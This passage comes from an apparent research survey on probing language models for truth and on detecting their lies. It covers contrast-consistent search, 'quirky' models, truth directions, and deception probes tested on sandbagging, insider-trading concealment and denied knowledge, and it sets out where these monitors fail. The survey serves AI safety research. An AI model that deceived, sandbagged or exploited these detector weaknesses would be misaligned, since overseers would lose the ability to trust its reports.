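Suppose the difference between the two halves of a pair has two coordinates. The first is 6 for Banana prompts and 2 for Shed prompts, because of these combinations. The second is +1 if the right answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the average difference is (4, 0). Subtracting it leaves +2 or −2 on the first coordinate and +1 or −1 on the second. The first coordinate varies more, so PCA's top component separates the prompts by random word rather than by right answer.

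Laurito and colleagues fix this by normalising each group of prompts separately. The average for the Banana group is (6, 0), so subtracting it leaves 0 on the first coordinate and +1 or −1 on the second. Researchers usually won't know which words or topics to group by, so an algorithm finds the groups by clustering the average of the two activations in each pair. Every pair contains one true and one false statement, so averaging cancels most of the truth signal and the algorithm is unlikely to group by truth.

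In Mistral-7B, an open model, cluster normalisation raised accuracy on film reviews with random words from 0.53 to 0.77 for CCS and from 0.51 to 0.81 for PCA. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94. Cluster normalisation should help most with distractions that split the prompts into clear groups. It would work badly if nearly all the questions in a cluster had the same answer, because subtracting the cluster's average would remove the answer too. Laurito and colleagues also say that the method can't distinguish what a model knows from what the model simulates someone else knowing.

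### Models trained to err on cue

To measure how well a method finds what a model knows, researchers need a model that represents the right answer while giving the wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made such models by training eight open models on each of 12 question sets. The resulting 96 "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic errors when it contains Bob. On addition problems, for example, the models learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

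With correct labels, a probe on the final layer could still recover the right answers in Bob's prompts with an AUROC of about 0.86, almost the same as in Alice's. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on easy questions in Alice's prompts and used them on hard questions in Bob's. This imitates the diamond example, where people can check only the simple cases. They measured how much each probe closed the gap between 0.53, the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels, and 0.87, the AUROC of one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts.

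| Probe, using contrast pairs | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with labels | 75% | not tested |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on differences | 54% | 36% |

CCS did fairly well when researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions, but that restriction is a kind of supervision because someone has to know which answers to trust. When they trained it on all the data, as intended, it closed only 15% of the gap. CCS may have picked up the difference between Alice's and Bob's prompts instead of the truth, much as it did with "Banana" and "Shed".

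The labelled probe's 75% result is encouraging for the simpler strategy of training on easy questions. But the quirky models learned to give correct answers in Alice's prompts during the same training in which they learned Bob's errors. If a model learned to mislead people in some other way, a probe might not find the truth in it so easily.

Mallen and colleagues also tried flagging untrustworthy answers without recovering the right ones. They recorded probe scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the scores were on new questions. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, but it can also flag a model that is being honest about something unfamiliar.

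### Unsupervised elicitation since 2025

By 2025, CCS had become a baseline for newer methods to beat. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a team that included Burns, developed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. It scores a labelled dataset as

U = α · Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

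The first term is high when the labels follow one pattern that the model recognises. The second penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The weight α balances the two. The search begins with about eight random labels, then adds or revises labels one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and, especially early on, some that lower it. Researchers then use the finished labels to train or prompt the model.

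| Task | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K, checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca, choosing the better of two chatbot replies | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

In the last column, the labels for the first two tasks come from the benchmarks, and each Alpaca label is one person's judgement. The comparison with CCS is uneven because CCS fits a single linear direction, while ICM can retrain the model on its labels. ICM also uses only the model's output probabilities, not its activations, so it isn't strictly targeted interpretability. If a model's outputs were systematically misleading, ICM would have no independent evidence to correct them.

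ICM offers some evidence against the worry about human simulators. Wen and colleagues used it to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators, so its labels can't simply be the ones people would give. But ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, it did no better than chance. Anthropic, the AI company where much of the team worked, adds that ICM can't handle long inputs because it has to fit many examples into one prompt.

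Some of ICM's success may have little to do with finding correct labels. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler methods on the same tasks. Giving a model examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the performance gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about the truth, so the examples presumably helped by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

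In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, an overlapping team (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) then tested a range of methods on data less favourable to them, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem lowered most methods' accuracy by over ten percentage points, while changing the tense of the solution usually lowered it by less than two. On political statements, nearly every method tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the team prompted for accuracy. Cluster normalisation, tried in a smaller set of tests, did not change the team's overall conclusions.

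They then varied the balance of the training data. CCS and PCA got worse on maths when every training solution was correct but, surprisingly, not when every one was wrong. Detecting malicious computer commands was harder. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, as they probably would be in practice, no method that trained on them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons between numbers reached 0.87 in the larger model but only 0.67 in the smaller one. The methods were also overconfident, scoring political value judgements, which have no correct answer, almost as decisively as maths solutions.

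Canavan and colleagues tried combining several probes, and also tried adding labelled easy examples to CCS. Both methods helped in some tests, but neither was reliable in all of them. They could measure these failures only because they had the correct answers. On a task that people can't check, a probe that had learned political leaning would still produce confident scores, and its users might not discover the error until it caused serious harm.

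## Whether models have a single representation of truth

A probe trained on easy statements can be trusted on hard ones only if the model represents truth the same way in both. If a model represented truth along one direction for geography and another for arithmetic, a probe trained on capital cities would be useless for checking sums.

### Early evidence for a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that a classifier could separate true statements from false ones using only a language model's activations. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes the classifier as a small neural network trained on statements about various topics. Azaria and Mitchell supplied the statements, so the model wasn't lying, despite their paper's title, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Their classifier wasn't linear, so it could have succeeded without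 any truth direction, for example by learning a different rule for each topic.

Marks and Tegmark's linear probes are better evidence for a truth direction, because probes trained on number comparisons also worked on Spanish vocabulary, which is hard to explain if each topic has its own rule. The steering experiment is weaker evidence. Its prompt asked LLaMA-2 to judge whether each statement was true, so it didn't show that the same direction matters when a model answers an ordinary question.

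### The negation problem

In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's kind of classifier failed on negated statements. "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, so adding "not" should reverse a truth probe's output. A probe trained only on statements without negation need not learn this, because it can classify every training example correctly by checking whether the city and the country go together.

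In the table below, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one.

| Statement | τ | p | τ × p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is +1 whenever the city and country match, with or without "not". It is therefore the same as truth for ordinary statements and the opposite for negated ones.

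Bürger and colleagues proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace of the activations. Along a general direction, t_G, true statements differ from false ones in the same way whether or not they are negated. Along a polarity-dependent direction, t_P, negation reverses the difference. Leaving out everything unrelated to truth, an activation is roughly

h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average activation for statements of that form.

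The formula shows when a probe will fail. Among ordinary statements, the true and false averages differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so a difference-of-means probe trained on them points along t_G + t_P. Among negated statements, the averages differ by 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between the probe's average scores for true and false negated statements is therefore proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

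If t_P is longer than t_G, this is negative, and the probe tends to score false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G, which separates true from false statements of both kinds. On this account, the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the training data, and the model has a general truth direction that a better probe could find.

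### Model size and layer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed the problem to the models instead. They trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on negated statements about the same topics. The probes transferred on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and five in Llama-3.1-70B. They transferred on all six only in the version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to follow instructions. Marks and Tegmark had also found that probes transferred better in larger models.

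Probes can succeed on untrained networks, so Bao and colleagues repeated a simpler test on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Probes trained and tested on ordinary statements about animals had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model, so training had created whatever the probes detected there. The count of topics on which probes succeeded is less convincing, because they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, even if it was barely better than chance.

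The result also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on simple statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

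Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variation each of Bürger's two directions explained. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction (t_P) explained about 38% and the general direction (t_G) about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. This fits the formula, which predicts reversed scores while t_P is stronger and correct scores once t_G is. Plausibly, the early layers represent the association between Paris and France, and later layers compute what the sentence says about them. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the computation, not a universal feature of truth.

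The result from Poulis and colleagues weakens Bao and colleagues' conclusion about model size. Bao and colleagues tested each model at a single layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For the 8-billion-parameter models this was layer 12 or 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. The probes may have failed on two topics because Bao and colleagues tested too early a layer. A test at one layer can't show whether a smaller model lacks a consistent truth direction or forms one in a later layer.

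### Harder statements and added instructions

A model can check "Paris is in France" by recalling one fact. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." At layer 25, probes trained on simple city statements worked on negated statements, on pairs joined by "and", and on counting statements that listed only two cities, where the model could just check both. They did much worse when the list had five cities.

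Training a probe on counting statements with two cities did not help. Its AUROC on five-city lists was 0.57, close to guessing, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the count was right that the first probe's direction did not capture. This is the clearest evidence in the study against a single truth direction, although the second probe may have learned some other feature that correlated with the label.

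Arithmetic gave mixed results. For equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, probes became accurate only in later layers. By layer 25 they also transferred to simple factual statements, with an average AUROC of 0.96, so simple arithmetic and simple facts seem to share much of their representation of truth. Probes did much worse on equations with two or three operations, and one trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. But Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could do these sums, so the probes may have failed because the model never worked out the answers and had no judgement to detect.

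The truth direction also changed when the researchers asked the model for a judgement. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement produced a direction almost at right angles to the one for the bare statement, while differently worded requests produced similar directions to one another. Some probes also generalized better when the prompt included a request. A probe trained on two-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements with a request, but transferred poorly without one. A model may do more to evaluate a statement when asked to judge it, in which case probes trained on bare statements and on explicit questions could be detecting two different computations.

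Bao and colleagues had more success with questions, which are closer to how people use these models. They trained probes on simple statements and applied them to answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written to trivia questions. Of all the answers, 55.3% were correct. Of the 80.3% that the probe accepted, 64.1% were correct. These figures imply that the probe accepted about 93% of the right answers and rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones. This is useful evidence that something carries over from statements to answers.

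Logic also rules out a truth probe that labels every sentence correctly. *Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) adapts Alfred Tarski's proof that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all its own sentences. A probe must mislabel the sentence "This probe will label this sentence false," because labeling it false makes it true and labeling it true makes it false. The same argument applies to any fixed classifier of sentences, including one that doesn't use a model's activations. But it gives no reason to expect a probe to mislabel statements about cities or sums.

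### What would count as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann also doubted that researchers knew what they were looking for. People reveal beliefs through many kinds of action, but a language model only produces text, or probabilities for the next token. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points out that anything in the prompt, or missing from it, can affect the response. Asking a model what it really thinks just gives it more text to respond to. A probe avoids this problem by reading the activations, but researchers then need a way to decide whether what it reads is a belief.

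Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four criteria for counting a model's internal representation as a belief. The representation should usually be right about things the model is in a position to know (accuracy). It should be logically consistent, so that a statement and its negation don't both score as true (coherence). It should work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and the model should rely on it when producing output (use). Coherence alone is weak evidence because many structures in a network can satisfy it. Contrast-consistent search had the same problem. Uniformity comes in degrees. A model with no uniform representation might still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't read them all from a single place.

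*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested models against all four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy and moderately well on coherence. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as use. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that were consistent across domains. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays.

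This evidence for uniformity has an alternative explanation. Suppose a model represents truth about cities along a direction c and truth about sums along a separate direction s. A probe trained on both subjects can use c + s as its direction and do well on each, even though the model has no shared representation of truth. A probe that works on a subject it was never trained on is therefore stronger evidence of a shared representation than a single direction that fits every subject in the training data. Probes failed this stronger test when applied to counting.

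### Whether the answer depends on the truth direction

Even a uniform truth direction might have little effect on what a model outputs. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, gave models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. The models then affirmed 41–89% of a set of false claims that people believed at the time, compared with 3–6% without the persona. Their truth-probe scores for these claims also moved towards "true".

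Ghosh removed the truth directions from the models' activations, and the persona's effect shrank by only 0–13%. If the persona changed the models' answers by changing what they represent as true, this removal should have stopped them from affirming most of the old beliefs. To take an invented example, if the persona raised the share of false claims affirmed from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would still leave the share at about 57%.

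Ghosh then used a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's scores had correlations of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but its direction accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences. Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect holds across the four families but less certain about the mechanism. The probes were all linear, so the models may have represented the same judgement in a nonlinear form that removing the direction left intact. Later layers may instead have rebuilt the judgement. The experiment is good evidence that the persona did not change the answers mainly through these particular directions, but much weaker evidence that no representation of truth was involved.

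Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Aristotle. According to their blog post on the work, they compared claims the figure would have believed with claims on the same topic that the figure would have rejected. Both kinds are false today, so a difference between their scores must come from the persona and not from present-day truth. They found that probes still scored the historical beliefs as false overall. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ghosh, because a score can move a long way towards "true" and still be on the false side of the threshold. The difference matters for monitoring, though, because a probe that follows the persona would miss a false claim that a probe tracking present-day truth would flag.

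Ghosh's result is also compatible with Mendozza and Søgaard's finding that steering along truth directions changes behaviour, because a persona and steering could change a model's answer through different mechanisms.

Earlier work had suggested that probes and answers draw on different computations. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined cases where a truth probe disagreed with the model's output and found no notable cluster of apparent deception. The probe and the output looked more like two ways of making a prediction that complemented each other when combined. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* describes a more specific finding by Anthropic researchers, that their model Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and a separate, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. If other facts work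 the same way, a probe trained on complete statements may be reading the second mechanism, while the answer to "What colour are bananas?" comes from the first.

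## Detecting lies instead of false statements

A probe that recognises false statements cannot by itself detect lies, because the same false sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake. Statements about the model itself are the hardest cases. For example, "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model has the answer and true otherwise. To identify a lie, researchers need separate evidence of what the model believes, which they usually get by asking the same question in a prompt that gives the model no reason to lie. If the model answers correctly there but wrongly under pressure, the wrong answer is probably a lie.

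### A probe for deceptive intent

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that a model intends to deceive, whatever the topic. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. In both cases they supplied the same factual statement as the model's reply and cut off its ending, so the reply might stop at "The blue whale is the", before the word that would make it true or false. A linear classifier learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. Since the reply was the same either way, the classifier couldn't succeed by judging whether it was true.

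To score a new reply of T tokens, the researchers average the probe's score over all of them:

score = (1/T) Σ w·h(t),

where w is the probe's direction and h(t) is the activation at token t. They set the threshold using Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests and replies, so that the probe should flag only 1% of harmless replies. The tests were quite unlike the training data. In one, a model conceals that it traded shares on inside information. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. A third consists of role-play scenarios that give the model a reason to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%.

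In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute report that they could reproduce this performance only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method calls for averaging the scores within each reply and setting a threshold that 1% of replies exceed. The code instead pooled the token scores from all replies and set a threshold that 1% of tokens exceeded. With the correct calculation, detection on the role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. They give no corrected figure for the other scenarios.

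Detection fell because the correct threshold was higher. Unequal reply lengths can cause such a gap. Suppose 98 ordinary replies have 300 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 4. The short replies contain only 10 of the 29,410 tokens, so the 99th percentile over tokens is 0. But they make up 2% of the replies, so the 99th percentile over replies is 4. A deceptive reply that scores 2 exceeds the token threshold but not the reply threshold.

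### How many flags would be real

A detector's usefulness also depends on how often the model lies. If a share r of replies are lies, and the detector has detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the share of its flags that are real is

r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f).

Suppose one reply in a thousand is a lie. Out of 100,000 replies, 100 are lies, and a probe that detects 73.2% of lies catches about 73 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest replies, or 999. Only about 7% of the flagged replies (73 of 1,072) are lies.

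With the original figure of 96%, about 9% of flags would be real, so the correction makes little difference to that share, but it raises the number of missed lies from 4 to 27. For half of the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.07%. If one reply in ten were a lie, 89% of flags would be real even at a false-positive rate of 1%.

A flag can still be a useful reason to look more closely. In the example, a check that takes more time and resources would have to examine only about 1% of all replies. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, say that developers mostly use probes as a low-compute first stage of a filter. But the 1% rate holds only for text like the replies used to set the threshold. A service with many users writing fiction could have far more false alarms, since *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*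 reports that the standard probe flagged many innocuous examples of fiction.

### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on a wider range of lies. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest replies that four open models wrote. The researchers took a model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserted when nothing pushed it to lie. They fine-tuned models to lie for two of the datasets.

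In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report results for Llama-3.3-70B by type of lie. The table compares the AUROC of the benchmark's own probe, which reads layer 20, with that of a probe they trained by the same recipe at layer 40, the middle of the model. Both probes were trained on paired honest and dishonest instructions.

| Type of lie | What the model does | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
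|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Tries to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | Follows a prompt that encourages lies about the world | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | Conceals its use of inside information | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm pressure, choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question when the context is harmful | 0.41 | 0.68 |
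| Harm pressure, knowledge | Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Gender secret | After fine-tuning, denies knowing the user's gender | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Neither layer works for every type of lie. Moving the probe to layer 40 seems to fix the detection of denied knowledge, but the probe then ranks honest replies above lies about insider trading.

The two scores for denied knowledge may have little to do with lying. Of Llama's 139 lies in that dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. Al Zami and colleagues found that scoring denials above claims of knowledge is enough to give an AUROC of 0.916. Scoring claims above denials would give 0.084. The probes' scores of 0.12 and 0.94 are close to these values, as expected if the probes happened to score claims higher at one layer and denials higher at the other.

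A probe can also rank replies well and still detect no lies. At the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of Alpaca replies, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies. Probes trained on instruction pairs were near chance on most of the datasets by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest replies classified correctly. A probe with 73.2% detection and 1% false positives would have a balanced accuracy of 0.86. Kretschmar and colleagues got the best overall results from a language model that read the transcripts, but it couldn't detect when the tested model falsely denied knowing an answer either, because the transcript doesn't show whether the tested model knows it.

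Some of the labels for multiple-choice lies are doubtful. Cooney and colleagues used a model trained to answer without refusing to check the answer keys behind Llama's labels. It disagreed with the key in 34% of cases marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. The checking model makes mistakes too, but manual spot checks found a similarly high error rate in the underlying question set. Random labelling errors would pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so they could make a working detector look ineffective here, but they can't explain a score as low as 0.12.

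Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tried to improve on these results with more varied training lies and more complex probes. They tested probes on four of the datasets using Mistral-Small-24B, at layers one-fifth and two-thirds of the way through the model. A linear probe's AUROC rose from 0.76 at the earlier layer to 0.84 at the later one on the convincing game, but fell from 0.64 to 0.31 on the multiple-choice lies. On denied knowledge, every probe trained on other lies scored between 0.12 and 0.19, except one that added a follow-up question about deception. A probe that could use products of pairs of activations did slightly worse on average than the linear one.

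Probes trained and tested on the same dataset did much better, reaching 0.94 on denied knowledge and 1.00 on the gender secret. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that a model's internal representation of a plain fabrication is inverted when it falsely denies hazardous knowledge. The wording of the denials is a simpler explanation for the reversed scores. The high scores within a dataset don't show which explanation is right, because a probe can also learn the wording of the dataset it was trained on.

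### Different probes for different lies

Several studies from 2026 offer explanations for this poor transfer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* proposes that lies are too varied for one detector. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

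They take this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the subject matter. But the probes learn to recognise the instruction, so changing it changes the training task, while swapping facts about whales for facts about history does not. The same pattern would appear if the probes detected only the instruction and the model had no intention to deceive.

The researchers then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 kinds for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797. The largest gain came on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they say elsewhere. A probe for dishonesty under pressure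 raised the AUROC on those questions from 0.374 to 0.697.

One of the MASK prompts asks the model to play a Boeing spokesperson and say whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies scored it as honest. The researchers suggest that the standard probe may respond when a model departs from what its role calls for, as this one did by telling the truth.

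Because the researchers chose these probes on the test data, 0.797 is an upper limit. They split each dataset in half to check how much of the advantage was real. The best probe on one half was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, but ranked among the top three in only 8. Some of the probes were also near duplicates. The scores of six, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85. There may be several kinds of deception for a probe to detect, though probably fewer than 16.

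### Restricting what a probe can use

If lies do share a signal, a probe may miss it by relying on features specific to its training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on the role-play scenarios and tested it on sandbagging and two insider-trading tasks, one where the model reports on its trade and one where it answers a question about the trade. The AUROC was 0.706 for the reports, 0.874 for the answers and 0.606 for sandbagging.

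They next found the 100 principal components of the training activations, the directions in which those activations vary most. They tried these components one at a time and kept whichever most improved performance on labelled examples from the new task. The probe used only the chosen components, and its weights still came from the role-play data alone. With 8 to 15 components on average, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on the trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. The role-play activations therefore contained information that transfers, but a probe with access to the full activations didn't use it well. Limiting the probe to the components it had weighted most heavily didn't help.

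The search needs labelled examples of the kind of lie it is meant to detect, and these often won't be available for a monitor. As a substitute, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from its highest- and lowest-scoring training examples, then rate how likely the component was to generalise. The 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on the trading reports, achieving 78% of the search's improvement. On sandbagging they scored only 0.662, achieving 25% of the improvement.

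The evidence for a shared signal is weaker than the study's results first suggest. The search ran separately for each task, and only five components appeared in more than one selection. So little overlap would also be expected if different lies need different probes.

Mahadik and Skapars restricted the probe without using examples from either dataset. They had two small Llama models answer the same questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character. They then reduced each reply to three numbers, its coordinates along the three main components of these vectors, and gave the probe only those numbers.

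Probes trained on these persona coordinates transferred better than ordinary probes between most pairs of datasets, though they sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. The deception test sets were small, with 40 to 201 replies each, and did not include cases of denied knowledge.

The method did worse than ordinary probes in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the characters for that model, trained probes on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. The three-coordinate probes had an average AUROC of 0.639, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes. A simpler detector, the difference between the average deceptive character and the average honest one, scored 0.832 without any training on lies.

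### Knowledge and persona as separate directions

All eight deceptive characters lie by controlling what they disclose. None claims to be ignorant, so Al Zami and colleagues added four that deny knowledge they have, along with six honest counterparts. With these characters added, the difference between the deceptive and honest averages scored 0.916, and it scored 0.912 on denied knowledge.

But the new characters had mostly made the direction respond to denials, whether or not they were lies. A direction built from the ten new characters alone flagged 88% of the lies about knowledge and 95% of the honest denials. It flagged almost none of the honest replies that claimed to know the answer.

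To remove the effect of wording, the researchers kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The three main persona directions had moderate scores, between 0.712 and 0.721, but random directions can match them. The middle 95% of scores from 1,000 random directions reached as high as 0.733. Random directions can do this well because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so a direction that picks up a difference in topic can partly separate them.

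The researchers then looked for knowledge directly. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus write 60 questions whose answers Llama knew and 60 that nobody could answer, and put the same denials after both sets. The difference between the two sets' average activations gave a knowledge direction without using any lies written by the model. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies, above the range of the random directions. An ordinary deception probe at the same layer scored 0.779, and the difference was not significant.

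Results in other models were uneven. Here too, every reply in a test had the same wording, or at least the same opening sentence.

| Model | Knowledge direction | Top of the random range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The Gemma test had only 34 lies, too few to support a firm conclusion. Even the stronger results don't establish that the direction represents knowledge. The unanswerable questions asked about unrecorded details of real places, and a text classifier could distinguish them from the answerable ones 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the kind of question.

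### Which explanations conflict

The view that different kinds of lie need different probes conflicts with the view that they share a signal that probes usually miss. If lies share no signal, training one probe on several kinds shouldn't help it catch a new kind.

Two studies found no benefit from more varied training data. Cooney and colleagues trained a single probe on the more varied instruction pairs from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* and tested it on prompted lies about trivia in 31 models. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large changes in both directions for individual models. This is evidence that the varied pairs don't produce a better universal probe, but it doesn't test whether a probe matched to one kind of lie would work. Moustafa and colleagues trained on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and the mixture was not the best training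 set for any of their four datasets.

Al Zami and colleagues got the opposite result with Llama-3.3-70B. With denied knowledge excluded, probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.758 on the others, while probes trained on all but one dataset averaged 0.915 on the one left out. This is hard to explain unless the remaining kinds of lie have something in common. The results may disagree because the training data came from different sources. Moustafa and colleagues used a synthetic collection of lies, whereas most of the data in the Llama experiment came from the model's own replies.

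The lies may have something other than deception in common. With denied knowledge again left out, a direction separating flatterers and yes-men from blunt critics averaged 0.936, compared with 0.917 for the direction built from deceptive characters. How well persona directions work also depends on the model. In Qwen, the expanded set of characters averaged only 0.453 across all the datasets, below an ordinary probe's 0.559.

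The persona and knowledge explanations differ mainly on denials, and a detector can combine the two directions. On Llama, adding the knowledge direction to the persona direction raised the average AUROC from 0.916 to 0.922, which was not a significant difference. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, the persona direction alone caught 47% of the lies, the combination caught 38%, and an ordinary probe caught 32%.

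Al Zami and colleagues also scored their detectors on eight held-out datasets from Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection competition. The combined detector averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th of 30 entries. The persona direction alone averaged 0.705, and an ordinary probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions averaged 0.784, which would have placed fifth.

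## Lie detectors tested on models with known hidden beliefs

Most of the lies in these benchmarks came from prompts that told or pressured the model to lie. A more serious worry is a model that acquires a hidden goal during training and then denies having it. Researchers lack good examples of this, so they build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as concealing a secret. A detector's score on a model organism is informative only if the model believes the opposite of what it asserts, which is hard to establish.

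### False statements that may not be lies

Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The claim is a lie only if the model still represents the sky as blue. The training may instead have changed the model's belief, or taught it to produce those words by reflex, without representing them as false. If a benchmark labels every such claim as a lie, a detector will score lower for correctly ignoring claims that the model believes or produces by reflex.

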